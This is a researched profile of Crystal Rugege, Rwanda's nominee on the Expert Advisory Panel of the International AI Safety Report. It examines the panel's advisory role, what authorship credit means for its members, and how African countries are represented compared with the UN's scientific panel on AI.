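# Crystal Rugege on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report

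## Who is Crystal Rugege, and what is the International AI Safety Report?

Crystal Rugege is the managing director of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Rwanda (C4IR Rwanda), a technology-policy centre, and Rwanda's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report. The report is a recurring synthesis of research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform many kinds of tasks, such as writing, coding and generating images. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. Governments and a few international organisations nominate the panel's members, who advise Bengio on the report's content.

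The interim report of May 2024 and the first full report of January 2025 both list Rugege among their contributors. The second full report, of February 2026, lists Rwanda among the nominating countries but does not name the panel members. The best evidence that Rugege was still on the panel while researchers were preparing that report is a member list that the UK government updated in July 2025.

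### Career and C4IR Rwanda

In a 2024 Brookings podcast interview, *Advancing tech, innovation, and AI governance in Africa*, Rugege says she joined IBM in Silicon Valley as a software engineer straight out of university, then took a master's degree at Carnegie Mellon University on the overlap between technology, policy, business and society. She joined Carnegie Mellon's staff in 2009 to help set up a campus in Rwanda. The plan went back to a 2007 conference in Kigali, which endorsed five centres of excellence to train Africans in information technology; Rwanda then invited the university to build one. Rugege recalls starting with a one-page memorandum of understanding. According to Saavedra's profile on the university's website, *Rugege's Vision Now a Reality*, she co-wrote, as part of a team, the white paper that became the framework for the campus, and led negotiations for it. She moved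 to Rwanda in 2011, and a first class of about 22 students started in August 2012. By October 2024 the campus had nearly 600 alumni from about 30 African countries. Rugege had left in 2020 to start C4IR Rwanda.

"Fourth Industrial Revolution" refers to the spread of AI, robotics, connected devices and similar technologies through the economy. The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting at Davos, launched a network of centres under that name in 2017. Rwanda's government signed its agreement with the Forum at Davos in 2020 and chose data governance and AI as the centre's subjects, according to the OECD's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR)*. The World Economic Forum's *C4IR Rwanda* says the centre launched on 31 March 2022 and that Rwanda's Ministry of Information Communication Technology and Innovation hosts it. In 2024 Rugege said the network had 19 centres and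 that Rwanda's was the only one in Africa.

The centre was working well before its official launch. One of the minister's first requests was that it review Rwanda's draft data protection law. Rugege's team consulted banks, telecoms companies, small businesses and cloud providers based abroad. The team did not want simply to copy the European Union's data protection rules, because Rwanda's economy has a different structure. Rugege says they considered, among other problems, how easily a very small firm could comply and what consent means when part of the population is not digitally literate. The law passed in October 2021. The centre also supported the drafting of Rwanda's national AI policy, as MINICT's *Artificial Intelligence Background* records.

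The centre and Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan startup, also built a system that translates between Kinyarwanda and English so that community health workers can consult a language model in Kinyarwanda, by voice or text. When Rugege described the project in October 2024, her team was comparing the models' clinical performance with Rwandan doctors' decisions. The team had also just begun a second phase, a silent field trial to test whether the models could flag high-risk cases earlier or reduce unnecessary referrals.

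Rugege still appears to run C4IR. The World Economic Forum's *Crystal Rugege*, an undated profile with a 2026 copyright line, describes her as its current managing director. On 8 June 2026, Rwanda's Cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency with a broader and more operational mandate than C4IR's. In The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency*, the minister, Paula Ingabire, said the agency would build on C4IR, not replace it. She described C4IR as a platform for policy innovation, coordination and regulatory experiments, and said the agency would handle implementation, infrastructure and the deployment of AI at scale. President Paul Kagame appointed three senior officials to the agency on 27 October, none of them Rugege, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

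### Where the report came from

The report began at the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the countries present agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. It was first called the "State of the Science Report". On 1 February 2024 the UK government renamed it and announced the panel in a press release titled *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. The panel then had 32 members, one from each of 30 countries, one from the European Union and one from the United Nations. The organisers took the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, as one of their models.

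The UK's AI institute still hosts the report's Secretariat, the staff who support the work, together with people from Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. However, the UK does not control the text. In the foreword to the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that it had been important to him that the government agreed to give the scientists complete independence. The Chair has ultimate responsibility for the report.

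*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks come with it, and what techniques exist to reduce those risks. The chapters on risk cover malicious use (fake content, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems, bias, loss of human control) and systemic risks, including effects on jobs, privacy and the environment. Neither full edition recommends specific policies. Both are meant to inform governments' choices by setting out the evidence, including the points on which experts disagree.

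The 2026 edition explains most clearly why governments would want such a report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A regular summary of the research gives officials in different countries the same starting point, though it doesn't remove the dilemma. This presumably matters most to governments with few AI specialists of their own.

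### The versions so far

The interim report came out in May 2024, in time for the AI Seoul Summit. It lists 75 names besides Bengio's: 32 panel members, 16 members of the writing group, one scientific coordinator and 26 senior advisers. The senior advisers are leading researchers, not government nominees.

The first full report followed in January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris. Bengio put the number of experts at 96, which matches the printed lists only if the Chair is counted. The UK government's web page for the edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, rounds the number up to 100. Counted the same way as Bengio's figure, the interim report had 76 contributors. The panel, which included Rugege, had grown to 33 members because the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, now had a nominee too. Roughly two-thirds of the 96 experts were writers or senior advisers.

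The second full report appeared in February 2026, ahead of the India AI Impact Summit, with contributions from over 100 experts. By then the number of nominating countries had fallen from 30 to 29 (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Rwanda was still among them, but the United States, which had a nominee on the UK government's list as late as July 2025, was not.

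Bengio and the lead writers also narrowed the subject matter of the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, alongside the journalist Maria Ressa, but it is a separate body with 40 members of its own, as the United Nations' *Panel Members* sets out. Rugege sits on the panel that advises on the International AI Safety Report.

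A yearly edition goes out of date quickly. Writing on the first full report ended on 5 December 2024, and before it was published, the AI company OpenAI released test results for a new model, o3, that were strong enough that Bengio added a note about them at the front. In 2025 the team began publishing shorter "key updates" between full editions. The first, published in October, covered advances in capabilities since January and what they implied for biological risks, cyber security and human oversight of AI systems (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*).

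### Rugege's name in the lists

The table gives each document's entry for Rwanda.

| Document | Date | Entry for Rwanda |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Crystal Rugege, National Center for AI and Innovation Policy |
| First full report | January 2025 | Crystal Rugege, Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution |
| UK government's list of panel members | July 2025 | Crystal Rugege, Managing Director, Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution |
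| First key update | October 2025 | None; 30 countries mentioned without names |
| Second full report | February 2026 | Rwanda named as a nominating country, no person named |

It is unclear when Rugege joined the panel. The February 2024 press release names only three of the 32 members, from Japan, the United Nations and the UK. The UK government published a full list the same day but has since revised it, as the update history of its *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) shows. Rugege may well have been Rwanda's nominee from the first day, but the earliest confirmed date of membership is May 2024.

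The interim report gives Rugege's affiliation as the "National Center for AI and Innovation Policy". It is unclear whether this was another name for C4IR Rwanda, a planned name that was later dropped, or a separate body. A separate body seems unlikely, because Rugege had led C4IR since 2020 and was still leading it in October 2024, which would mean a move to another institution and back within a few months. The name cannot refer to the National Artificial Intelligence Agency, which the Cabinet approved only two years after the interim report. The affiliation could also be a mistake. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, the notice that carries the July 2025 list, mistakenly gives the South Korean nominee the Nigerian nominee's exact job title, so a printed affiliation is fairly weak evidence of where someone worked.

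The same July list is the main evidence connecting Rugege with the 2026 edition. Six of the 33 seats changed between January and July 2025: Kenya, the OECD, the United Arab Emirates and the United States had new names, and Australia and the Philippines were awaiting nominations. So the list was being updated while work on the next edition was under way, and it still named Rugege for Rwanda. She is one of 26 people who appear in all three of the lists that print names. The October update and the February 2026 report both refer readers to the report's website for the membership. Rwanda may have changed its nominee after July 2025, though nothing in these documents suggests it did.

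The writing group drafted the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and Rugege's panel advised. The Social Science Research Council's catalogue entry lists her and the rest of the panel as authors, which could suggest that she wrote part of it. Both full editions carry a disclaimer about whose views they contain. The 2025 disclaimer states categorically that the report does not represent the views of any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of the governments that supported it. A finding in the report is therefore not evidence of what Rugege or Rwanda's government thinks.

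## What could a panel member do, and who had the last word?

A member of the Expert Advisory Panel could comment on drafts, argue a point in meetings with the Chair, and have an unresolved disagreement printed in the report. No member could block a sentence or insist on one in the main text, and Bengio, as Chair, had the last word. The UK government set out these rules in a short document of principles and procedures on 1 February 2024, the day it announced the panel. The panel's comments are not known to have been published, so the rules are the best guide to what Rugege could have done as a member.

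### The procedure, step by step

Governments chose the panel's members by nominating them. The rules set no qualifications for nominees, so a government could send an academic, an official or, as Rwanda did, the head of a policy centre. The Secretariat organised the panel together with the governments. The rules also called for a review of the membership after each AI summit.

The panel had to meet at least twice during the preparation of each report, with Bengio chairing, and members gave feedback on drafts through these meetings. The Secretariat collated their comments and coordinated the edits. Any comment from Rugege would therefore have reached the text through the Secretariat, alongside comments from about 30 other members.

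When members disagreed, the Chair and the Secretariat were to work towards consensus. If the meetings did not produce one, the Chair decided. The rules contain no vote, veto or appeal. The Chair had the final say on the report's scope, the choice of writers, and the content, down to the wording. This makes the panel much weaker than the governments in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

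Finally, the panel saw a near-final version. Members who still disagreed could have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. This was the closest thing members had to a right, although the rules don't specify who writes the note or how long it can be.

According to the UK government, the Chair and the panel agreed on these procedures. If so, the members accepted from the start that their role was advisory. Rugege may not have been among them, since the earliest confirmed date of her membership is three months later.

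### How the panel differed from the other groups

Several groups worked on the report, and two of them have "advisory" or "advisers" in their names.

| Group | Who chose or organised it | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert Advisory Panel | Governments, the EU, the UN and later the OECD | Advise the Chair and comment on drafts |
| Writing group | The Chair | Draft the report |
| Senior advisers | The Chair | Give the writers direction, advice and support |
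| Outside reviewers | The Secretariat | Comment on drafts |

Rugege appears only as a panel member.

Each edition had more outside reviewers than the last. For the interim report, Bengio kept companies out to avoid conflicts of interest and took input from very few civil society organisations. He then called for evidence from both. The January 2025 edition, published by the UK government, thanks 19 civil society organisations and 14 companies for reviewing it. The February 2026 edition thanks 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies. One of the 18 was Digital Umuganda, the startup that worked with C4IR Rwanda on the Kinyarwanda system for health workers. The published documents do not show whether Rugege had any part in bringing it in.

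The UK government also says that neither industry nor governments influenced the content of the 2025 edition. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with a panel of government nominees, several of them serving officials, who commented on the drafts. It more plausibly means that governments could offer advice through their nominees but had no power to decide the content. This fits both the 2024 rules and the government's account of the review, in which the Chair and writers considered all the feedback and used it where they thought it was needed.

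### Were the rules revised for the 2026 edition?

The 2024 rules covered only the first two publications, which turned out to be the interim report and the first full report. They called for a review and an update before any further publications. The UK government's page for the procedures shows no such update, and the only change logged since the original publication is the new member list of July 2025. The series has since moved to its own website, so a revised text may exist elsewhere.

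In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe a somewhat different process. Specialists from outside the team read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers and the Chair consider the comments and incorporate them "where appropriate". The description doesn't mention panel meetings, a search for consensus or an option to record a dissent. Those steps may have continued, but in the published account the panel was one of several groups of reviewers in 2026.

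The same edition states that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. This may be partly to protect the nominees, since an official whose government opposes a certain kind of regulation can more easily sit on a panel that takes no position on it.

It is less clear whether the panel still helped to set the scope. In his foreword, Bengio attributes the narrower focus on emerging risks to "extensive consultation", but he doesn't name those consulted. Rugege and the other nominees may have had a say in the decision to drop bias, privacy and other topics from the 2026 edition, or they may have seen it only after Bengio had made it.

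### What the panel did in 2024, and who dissented

The interim report gives the most specific account of the panel's work. In his foreword, Bengio credits the members with helping to shape the report's scope at the start and later commenting on the full draft, and says their comments broadened and strengthened the text. Advice could probably make the most difference on scope, because the report was published only about six months after the summit. In a closing note, Bengio acknowledges that the short time forced difficult decisions about procedure and scope, and left many important issues out or only briefly covered. He thanks the panel as a whole, without saying what Rugege or any other member contributed.

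Page 86 of the interim report, headed "Differing views", shows how the rule on dissent worked in practice. Bengio printed two notes there, both by Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, from the national research funder Science Foundation Ireland. In the first, Seoighe objected that the general tone was too negative. He accepted that the report described the future of AI as open, but thought the language could make readers think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice of the report.

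In the second note, Seoighe asked for future editions to assess the social and technical aspects of what generative AI does to education, democratic processes and the information ecosystem. He also wanted them to cover regulatory approaches that could reduce such risks, and the role of human rights assessments before AI systems are built and released. He considered the report's failure to discuss rights assessments a significant omission.

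The notes appear in summary form, without a reply from the Chair. The first full report took up at most part of the request. It has a chapter on the manipulation of public opinion, but the contents list has no heading for regulation or human rights assessments, and the part on managing risks is still about "technical approaches". The request on regulation may have been hard to reconcile with the principle that the report should stay neutral on policy, although a report can describe the available approaches without recommending one. The 2025 edition acknowledges near the front that AI helps people and organisations most of the time, but it is unknown whether Seoighe's complaint about tone had anything to do with that. He stayed on the panel and was still Ireland's nominee in July 2025.

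Rugege has no known dissent in any edition. Neither note in the interim report is hers, and the two full editions list no "Differing views" page in their contents. The rules allowed dissent in a footnote, so the missing page does not completely rule out a dissent.

The absence of a note from Rugege is weak evidence of what she thought. In May 2024, 31 of the 32 members left no note, including the nominees of China and the United States, and it would be surprising if all 31 agreed with every finding. A member might have got the change she asked for, or decided that a remaining objection was too minor to print. One can probably infer only that Rugege did not want to publicly record an unresolved objection to the interim report.

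### What a name on the report means

The suggested citations in both full editions include "C. Rugege". The 2026 citation also supplies names missing from that edition's contributors page. The author list that Bengio and colleagues posted with the report on arXiv, a server for research papers, has 92 names. The 32 people listed after the senior advisers are in alphabetical order, one for each of the panel's seats (29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN), and Rugege is among them. Her place there is better evidence that she was on the panel for the 2026 edition than the government's July 2025 list, which predates publication by seven months. The printed citation also names Edward Felten, a computer scientist whom the contributors page does not mention, but the two lists agree on Rugege.

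Rugege is not on the arXiv author list of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025). The 44 people listed are the Chair, the writers, the scientific coordinator and the senior advisers. All 32 panel members are absent, although the report's own list of contributors puts them directly below the Chair. A French research archive, however, lists panel members as authors of the same report, with Bengio first.

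On arXiv, Rugege went from contributor to author between May 2024 and January 2025, with no sign that her role had changed. The difference seems to come from how people filled in the author field. The UK government's rules provide "shared credit as contributors" for writers and senior advisers but do not mention credit for the panel, so they do not settle whether she was an author.

In most scientific papers, an author has done some of the work and takes some responsibility for the result. Readers cannot assume either about a panel member, because the Chair is responsible for the text and the disclaimer applies to every member. The interim report has the same categorical disclaimer as the 2025 edition. Bengio and colleagues softened it in 2026 to "does not necessarily represent", which is more accurate, since some members presumably agree with much of the text. Readers still cannot tell which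 members agree with which parts.

In the arXiv summary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues refer to over 100 contributing experts and write that "these independent experts collectively had full discretion" over the content. Read on its own, this could mislead readers into thinking that the panel shared that discretion. The edition itself is more precise and gives full discretion to the writing team, under the Chair's leadership. Only that version is consistent with the 2024 rules.

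The contributors speak as a group in a few places. In the 2025 edition, published by the UK government, they write as "we, the experts contributing to this report" and say that they still disagree on questions minor and major, but consider the report essential for improving collective understanding of the technology. If Rugege's name endorses anything, it is probably a claim about as general as this.

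Her name in a citation is therefore good evidence that she sat on the panel and had the chance to comment, but not that she wrote any passage or agrees with a given finding. For example, the 2026 edition estimates that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The author list alone doesn't justify citing Rugege for that figure, however well placed she may be to judge it.

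Panel members also had a task after publication. The UK government's notice listing them says they "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". The 2024 procedures contain no such duty, and the notice does not explain what counts as promotion or whether anyone checks. The expectation applied to every nominee, including Seoighe, who had found the interim report too negative. A member could presumably meet it by presenting the findings as the report's own, without adopting them as personal views or their government's position.

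## How well were African and other global-majority countries represented?

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the three African countries among the 30 that nominated panel members for the January 2025 edition. All three kept their seats for the 2026 edition. However, no writer of any edition listed an African institution as an employer. The writers and the Chair had much more influence over the text than the panel did.

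### The panel's seats

"Global majority" usually means the peoples and countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. There is no official list, so the count depends on which countries one includes. Of the 30 countries on the UK government's January 2025 list, 17 are in those regions, if Türkiye is counted as part of the Middle East. That total includes Japan, Singapore and Israel, which most people don't have in mind when they use the term. Excluding the seven high-income countries (Chile, Israel, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates) leaves 10. Africa has three of the 30 seats, or 10%, compared with 54 of the UN's 193 member states, or 28%.

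Rwanda was the only country on the panel in the World Bank's low-income group, the poorest of four. This was true for both full editions of the report, according to copies of the classification kept by two medical bodies: ESRA's *World Bank List 2025* (2025), from January 2025, and the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Glasgow's *Low/Lower-Middle Income Economy Countries* (2025), from December. India, Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines were in the next group up. Rugege was therefore the only nominee from a low-income country, but Rwanda may not be typical of such countries because it has a national AI policy and a centre devoted to AI.

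Rwanda's nominee, Rugege, and Nigeria's, Olubunmi Ajala, an adviser to the communications minister, served on the panel for all three editions. Mary Kerema of Kenya's ICT ministry held her country's seat on an interim basis in May 2024. Nusu Mwamanzi of the same ministry held it in January 2025, and Kerema had returned by July. The 2026 edition's author list includes Rugege, Ajala and Kerema. Of the 32 panel members on that list, 24 had also served for both earlier editions, so Rugege's and Ajala's long service was normal.

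Bengio confirmed at the time that the United States had declined to back the 2026 edition, but the country's departure from the panel barely changes Africa's share of the members.

### Why these three African countries?

The rules that the UK government published in February 2024 gave a panel seat to a nominee from each nation "present" at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, so the summit's guest list determined which countries were represented. The rules contain no regional quota, only a general aim to include people of diverse backgrounds where relevant.

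*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's list of confirmed attendees, dates from the day before the summit opened. It names 27 governments besides the UK's, of which only Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are African. All 27 later received seats on the panel, as did Chile and Mexico, which are not on the list. The UK government later described the panel as nominees of the 30 nations "invited" to the summit, and "invited" therefore fits better than "present".

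When the UK government announced the panel, it called the nominating countries "leading AI nations". The published documents don't explain why it invited these three African governments and not, say, South Africa's or Egypt's. It may have invited Rwanda because of the country's reputation for technology policy, but this is a guess.

Seats for international organisations could have made up some of the difference. The European Union has a seat on the panel in addition to its member states' seats, and the OECD gained one later. The African Union has none, and it was not among the multilateral organisations confirmed for the Bletchley summit. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights attended in the academia and civil society category, which did not bring a seat.

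### Writers, advisers and reviewers

The panel could only advise, so the other groups are worth counting separately. The table counts people and organisations by where their institution is, because the contributor lists don't give nationalities.

| Group | Interim report, May 2024 | First full report, January 2025 | Second full report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with a panel nominee | 3 of 30 African | 3 of 30 | 3 of 29 |
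| Writers, including scientific leads | 0 of 17 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 33 |
| Senior advisers | 1 of 26 | 1 of 32 | 0 of 24 |
| Reviewing organisations | 0 of 5 | 2 of 33 | 4 or 5 of 48 |

Asia was only slightly better represented among the writers. Two of the 30 in January 2025 listed Asian institutions, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Concordia AI in Beijing. In 2026 only the Concordia AI writer remained. Almost all the others worked in North America or Europe.

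Olubayo Adekanmbi is the only senior adviser in the table. Bengio's interim report lists him at Data Science Nigeria, and the 2025 edition says he contributed before moving to EqualyzAI, a Nigerian company. He is not among the advisers to the 2026 edition. Jane Munga, an adviser to both full editions, works on African technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. She is not in the table because Carnegie is an American think tank. The measure is crude, since it would also miss a writer who grew up in Lagos and teaches in California.

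The number of African organisations reviewing the report rose with each edition. For the interim report, the Secretariat thanked only organisations based in the UK. Two African organisations reviewed the January 2025 edition: the Certa Foundation in Kigali, through its Center for Law and Innovation, and Lelapa AI, a South African company. The Certa Foundation also reviewed the 2026 edition, joined by Digital Umuganda, a Kigali startup that has worked with C4IR Rwanda, and two Nairobi organisations, the African Centre for Technology Studies and the technology company Qhala. That makes four African reviewers, or five counting the Equiano Institute, a research group focused on Africa. Two of them are Rwandan, a large share for a small country.

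African participation therefore grew only among the reviewers, who comment on a draft that others wrote. Reviewers can correct a false statement about Kenya, but they probably find it much harder to add a new topic at that stage.

### The AI research divide in the 2025 edition

Who took part is an imperfect guide to what the report covers. The UK government's January 2025 edition has no African writers by the count above, but it treats the "global AI R&D divide", the concentration of AI research and development in a few countries and companies, as a systemic risk. The section on this divide takes up four of the roughly 95 pages on risks.

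The International AI Safety Report states that developers in the United States produced 56% of notable general-purpose AI models in 2023. It attributes the global divide in AI development mainly to the cost of computing power. In November 2024, a top-tier AI chip typically cost $20,000–30,000, and a leading model needed thousands or tens of thousands of them. Ten thousand chips would have cost $200–300 million, before electricity, buildings or staff. The cost of training the most advanced models had been growing two- to threefold a year for eight years, and the report states that it could pass $1 billion by 2027.

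Researchers who cannot afford to train a large model usually start from an open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Companies in countries with strong digital infrastructure make most of these models. The training data contain relatively little text in non-Western languages, so the models are less accurate in those languages. Copyright and privacy restrictions can also limit what researchers may do with the models. Researchers often need partners in richer countries to get computing power and publish in leading venues. Some move to those countries, which widens the gap between countries further.

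Weak performance in African languages is also a form of bias, which the 2025 edition covers in a separate eight-page section. The divide makes this bias harder to fix because the people best placed to notice errors in Kinyarwanda or Hausa rarely train the models.

Poorer countries do contribute labour to AI development. AI companies outsource data collection, cleaning and labelling to firms that employ workers there, often on short contracts with few protections. The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that this work creates opportunities, but also cites research showing that some workers must view graphic content, which can cause post-traumatic stress disorder.

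The section is pessimistic about remedies. Large companies have paid for AI training programmes across Africa, Asia and Latin America, but the International AI Safety Report found no evidence that these lead to more significant AI models. New data centres might stand unused if there are too few specialists. Microsoft had announced a $1 billion initiative in Kenya that included a data-centre campus. According to the report, such projects were likely to improve access to computing power but do little about the divide. In countries like Nigeria, electricity grids and internet networks alone would need billions of dollars. The main encouraging figure comes from India, where the concentration of skilled AI workers had risen by 263% since 2016.

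Producing significant AI models is a demanding standard for judging a training programme. A country such as Rwanda might gain a lot from people who can adapt and evaluate other countries' models, even if it never trains a large one. This section has little evidence on whether programmes produce people with those skills.

The writers also note that measures of the divide often count papers in leading journals and conferences, all of which publish in English. Visa rules and fees keep many researchers from poorer countries away from those venues. This affects the International AI Safety Report because it synthesizes published research. Even a panel with many more African members would have found fewer studies on Africa than on the United States.

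### The narrower scope of the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to emerging risks. They list bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as dropped topics, but they also removed the sections on the research divide and market concentration. The chapter on systemic risks now covers jobs and human autonomy. The published documents do not show whether any panel member argued for or against these changes.

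Complementing the work of the UN's scientific panel was only part of the reason. Bengio also argues in his foreword that rigorous analysis is especially valuable for emerging risks because so much about them is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues trace the distinction to the declaration governments issued at Bletchley, which singled out safety risks at the frontier of AI but also recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness and privacy.

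Africa still appears in the 2026 edition, mainly as a place where few people use AI. The report estimates that at least 700 million people worldwide used leading AI systems every week, and that more than half the population used AI in some countries, compared with probably under 10% across much of Africa. Low use limits some harms, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but it gives little protection against scams or cyberattacks, because the attacker can be anywhere.

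Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, took a broader view of safety in a foreword. He wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and he called for fair access to computing power and data. The section missing from the new edition covered similar subjects.

### Does AI safety work neglect African concerns?

Some African experts define the problem differently from the 2026 edition. At a roundtable on safe AI for Africa in February 2026, Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said he wanted to avoid AI systems that create dependency instead of building capacity, and systems that take data from Africa while the value accumulates elsewhere. He also warned of "digital neocolonialism". Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) reports his remarks and spells his name Tigo.

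Thigo was talking about AI in Africa rather than the International AI Safety Report, but his list is a useful test of the report. Dependency is a central theme of the 2025 edition's section on the research divide, and the section's account of data work covers part of his point about extraction. Neither subject has its own section in the 2026 edition, so an African official who wanted a summary of the evidence on them would have to go back to the 2025 edition, which the writers finished in December 2024.

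The case for a narrow scope is still fairly strong. A report that covers everything tends to cover most things thinly, and four pages on the research divide could not settle much. Frontier risks also matter to poorer countries. If AI helped someone start an epidemic, countries with weak health systems would probably suffer most, even if hardly anyone there used AI. Officials in those countries also have fewer specialists to consult about such risks.

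The claim that the report complements other work holds only if someone else covers the topics it leaves out. Nobody at the UN had done so by February 2026, as the scientific panel's members took office only that month. Their preliminary report, published on 1 July, has seven domains, including environmental implications, economic implications, and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bias and privacy fit under human rights, and the research divide could come under economics, though no domain is named after any of the three. It is therefore plausible that the two reports divide the work between them, but the wider topics went without a new assessment for several months.

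### How the UN's scientific panel compares

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, eight listed under African countries: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. None is from Rwanda or Kenya. Africa's share is 20%, twice its share of the country seats on the Expert Advisory Panel. The eight also come from a wider range of regions, including North and southern Africa. Three of the countries (Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Uganda) are low-income.

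The global majority as a whole has similar representation on both panels, but the UN panel gives Africa a larger part of it. By the same geographical rule, and counting the Caribbean with Latin America, 24 of the UN panel's 40 members (60%) are from the global majority, compared with 57% of the countries with nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel in January 2025.

Members of the UN panel also often work outside their home countries. According to their United Nations profiles, Senegal's Adji Bousso Dieng works at Princeton, Egypt's Mennatallah El-Assady at ETH Zürich and Nigeria's Rita Orji at Dalhousie University in Canada. Others work in Africa, such as Joyce Nakatumba Nabende at Makerere University in Uganda and Vukosi Marivate at the University of Pretoria, who co-founded Lelapa AI. Ethiopia's Girmaw Abebe Tadesse heads a Microsoft lab in Kenya. IDRC, Canada's development research agency,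 says three panel members lead research at AI labs it supports in public universities in sub-Saharan Africa. One of them, Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso, is also a professor in Luxembourg.

The UN took open applications for its Scientific Panel on AI. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied between 25 September and 31 October 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The UN considered expertise first, then the range of disciplines, geographical and gender balance, and the inclusion of developing countries, with "due consideration" to nominations from governments. The Secretary-General proposed 40 names and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two members may share a nationality, and all serve in a personal capacity. Their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific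 Panel on AI*.

The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries. Rwanda is one of more than 150 UN member states with nobody on the panel, so its absence is not much of a snub.

It is less clear which method serves African governments better. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating the experts and some role in guiding the panel. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke sees a trade-off, since too much government involvement damages scientific credibility, while complete isolation can make the findings irrelevant to policy.

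The Expert Advisory Panel's nomination process is closer to what the developing countries asked for, because each government picks its own nominee. All three African nominees in 2025 came from a ministry or, in Rugege's case, a centre that a ministry hosts. This gives Rwanda's government a direct channel to the Chair, which it lacks at the UN. The 51 African governments without a nominee don't have this channel because the UK did not invite them to Bletchley.

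## What has Rugege said about AI governance, and about the panel?

Rugege has made no known public statement about the Expert Advisory Panel or the International AI Safety Report. The fullest source for her general views on AI governance is a podcast interview she gave to Brookings, an American think tank, in October 2024. She also spoke at the Global AI Summit on Africa, which her centre hosted in Kigali in April 2025. She may have discussed the panel at a later or smaller event that got little press coverage.

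The UK government expected panel members to promote the report's findings at home. Rugege could have done this privately rather than through a speech or an article, since she heads a centre hosted by a ministry and has easy access to officials. Others have linked the report to Rwanda in print. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, which proposes an agenda for the continent's own safety work, notes that representatives from Rwanda, Nigeria and Kenya advised on the 2025 edition.

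### The October 2024 interview

Rugege was already on the panel when she spoke to Landry Signé, the Brookings fellow who hosts the podcast, but neither of them mentioned the panel. Signé listed several of her awards in his introduction. His questions were about her career, Rwanda's policies and the economic uses of AI, so the omission is weak evidence of how much the panel mattered to her.

Rugege came closest to discussing the panel when she said that Africa is "often underrepresented in the global fora" on AI governance. She found this hard to reconcile with the continent's growing workforce, which she expects to become the world's digital workforce. She didn't name any particular body, including the panel, where she held one of the three African seats. One of the three priorities in C4IR Rwanda's five-year strategy, launched in 2024, is to give Africa a larger role in global debates on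 AI governance. The other two are an innovation lab to build and pilot AI applications, and a programme to develop talent and connect African experts abroad with projects on the continent.

Rugege argued that strong governance instruments do not yet suit Rwanda. Few people there use AI, and she said "we don't know enough" about how it will affect the country. The government therefore wanted a policy that would stimulate innovation, with guardrails to keep AI safe, inclusive and responsible. She took a similar position when the centre launched in 2022, describing its role in ITWeb Africa's *Rwanda, WEF launch Africa’s first C4IR* as "responsibly accelerating technological adoption".

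This is one answer to the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe in the 2026 edition. If officials write strict rules before they know what goes wrong locally, they may target the wrong problems and discourage the pilots that would have produced the evidence. The weakness of the argument is that a technology can cause harm before many people have adopted it. Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, makes this point in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026). Dealers in Rwanda already sell imported vehicles with autonomous-driving hardware, although nobody has certified those features for local use. If a driver switched them on and hit someone, Mugisha writes, it is unclear who would be responsible under Rwandan law.

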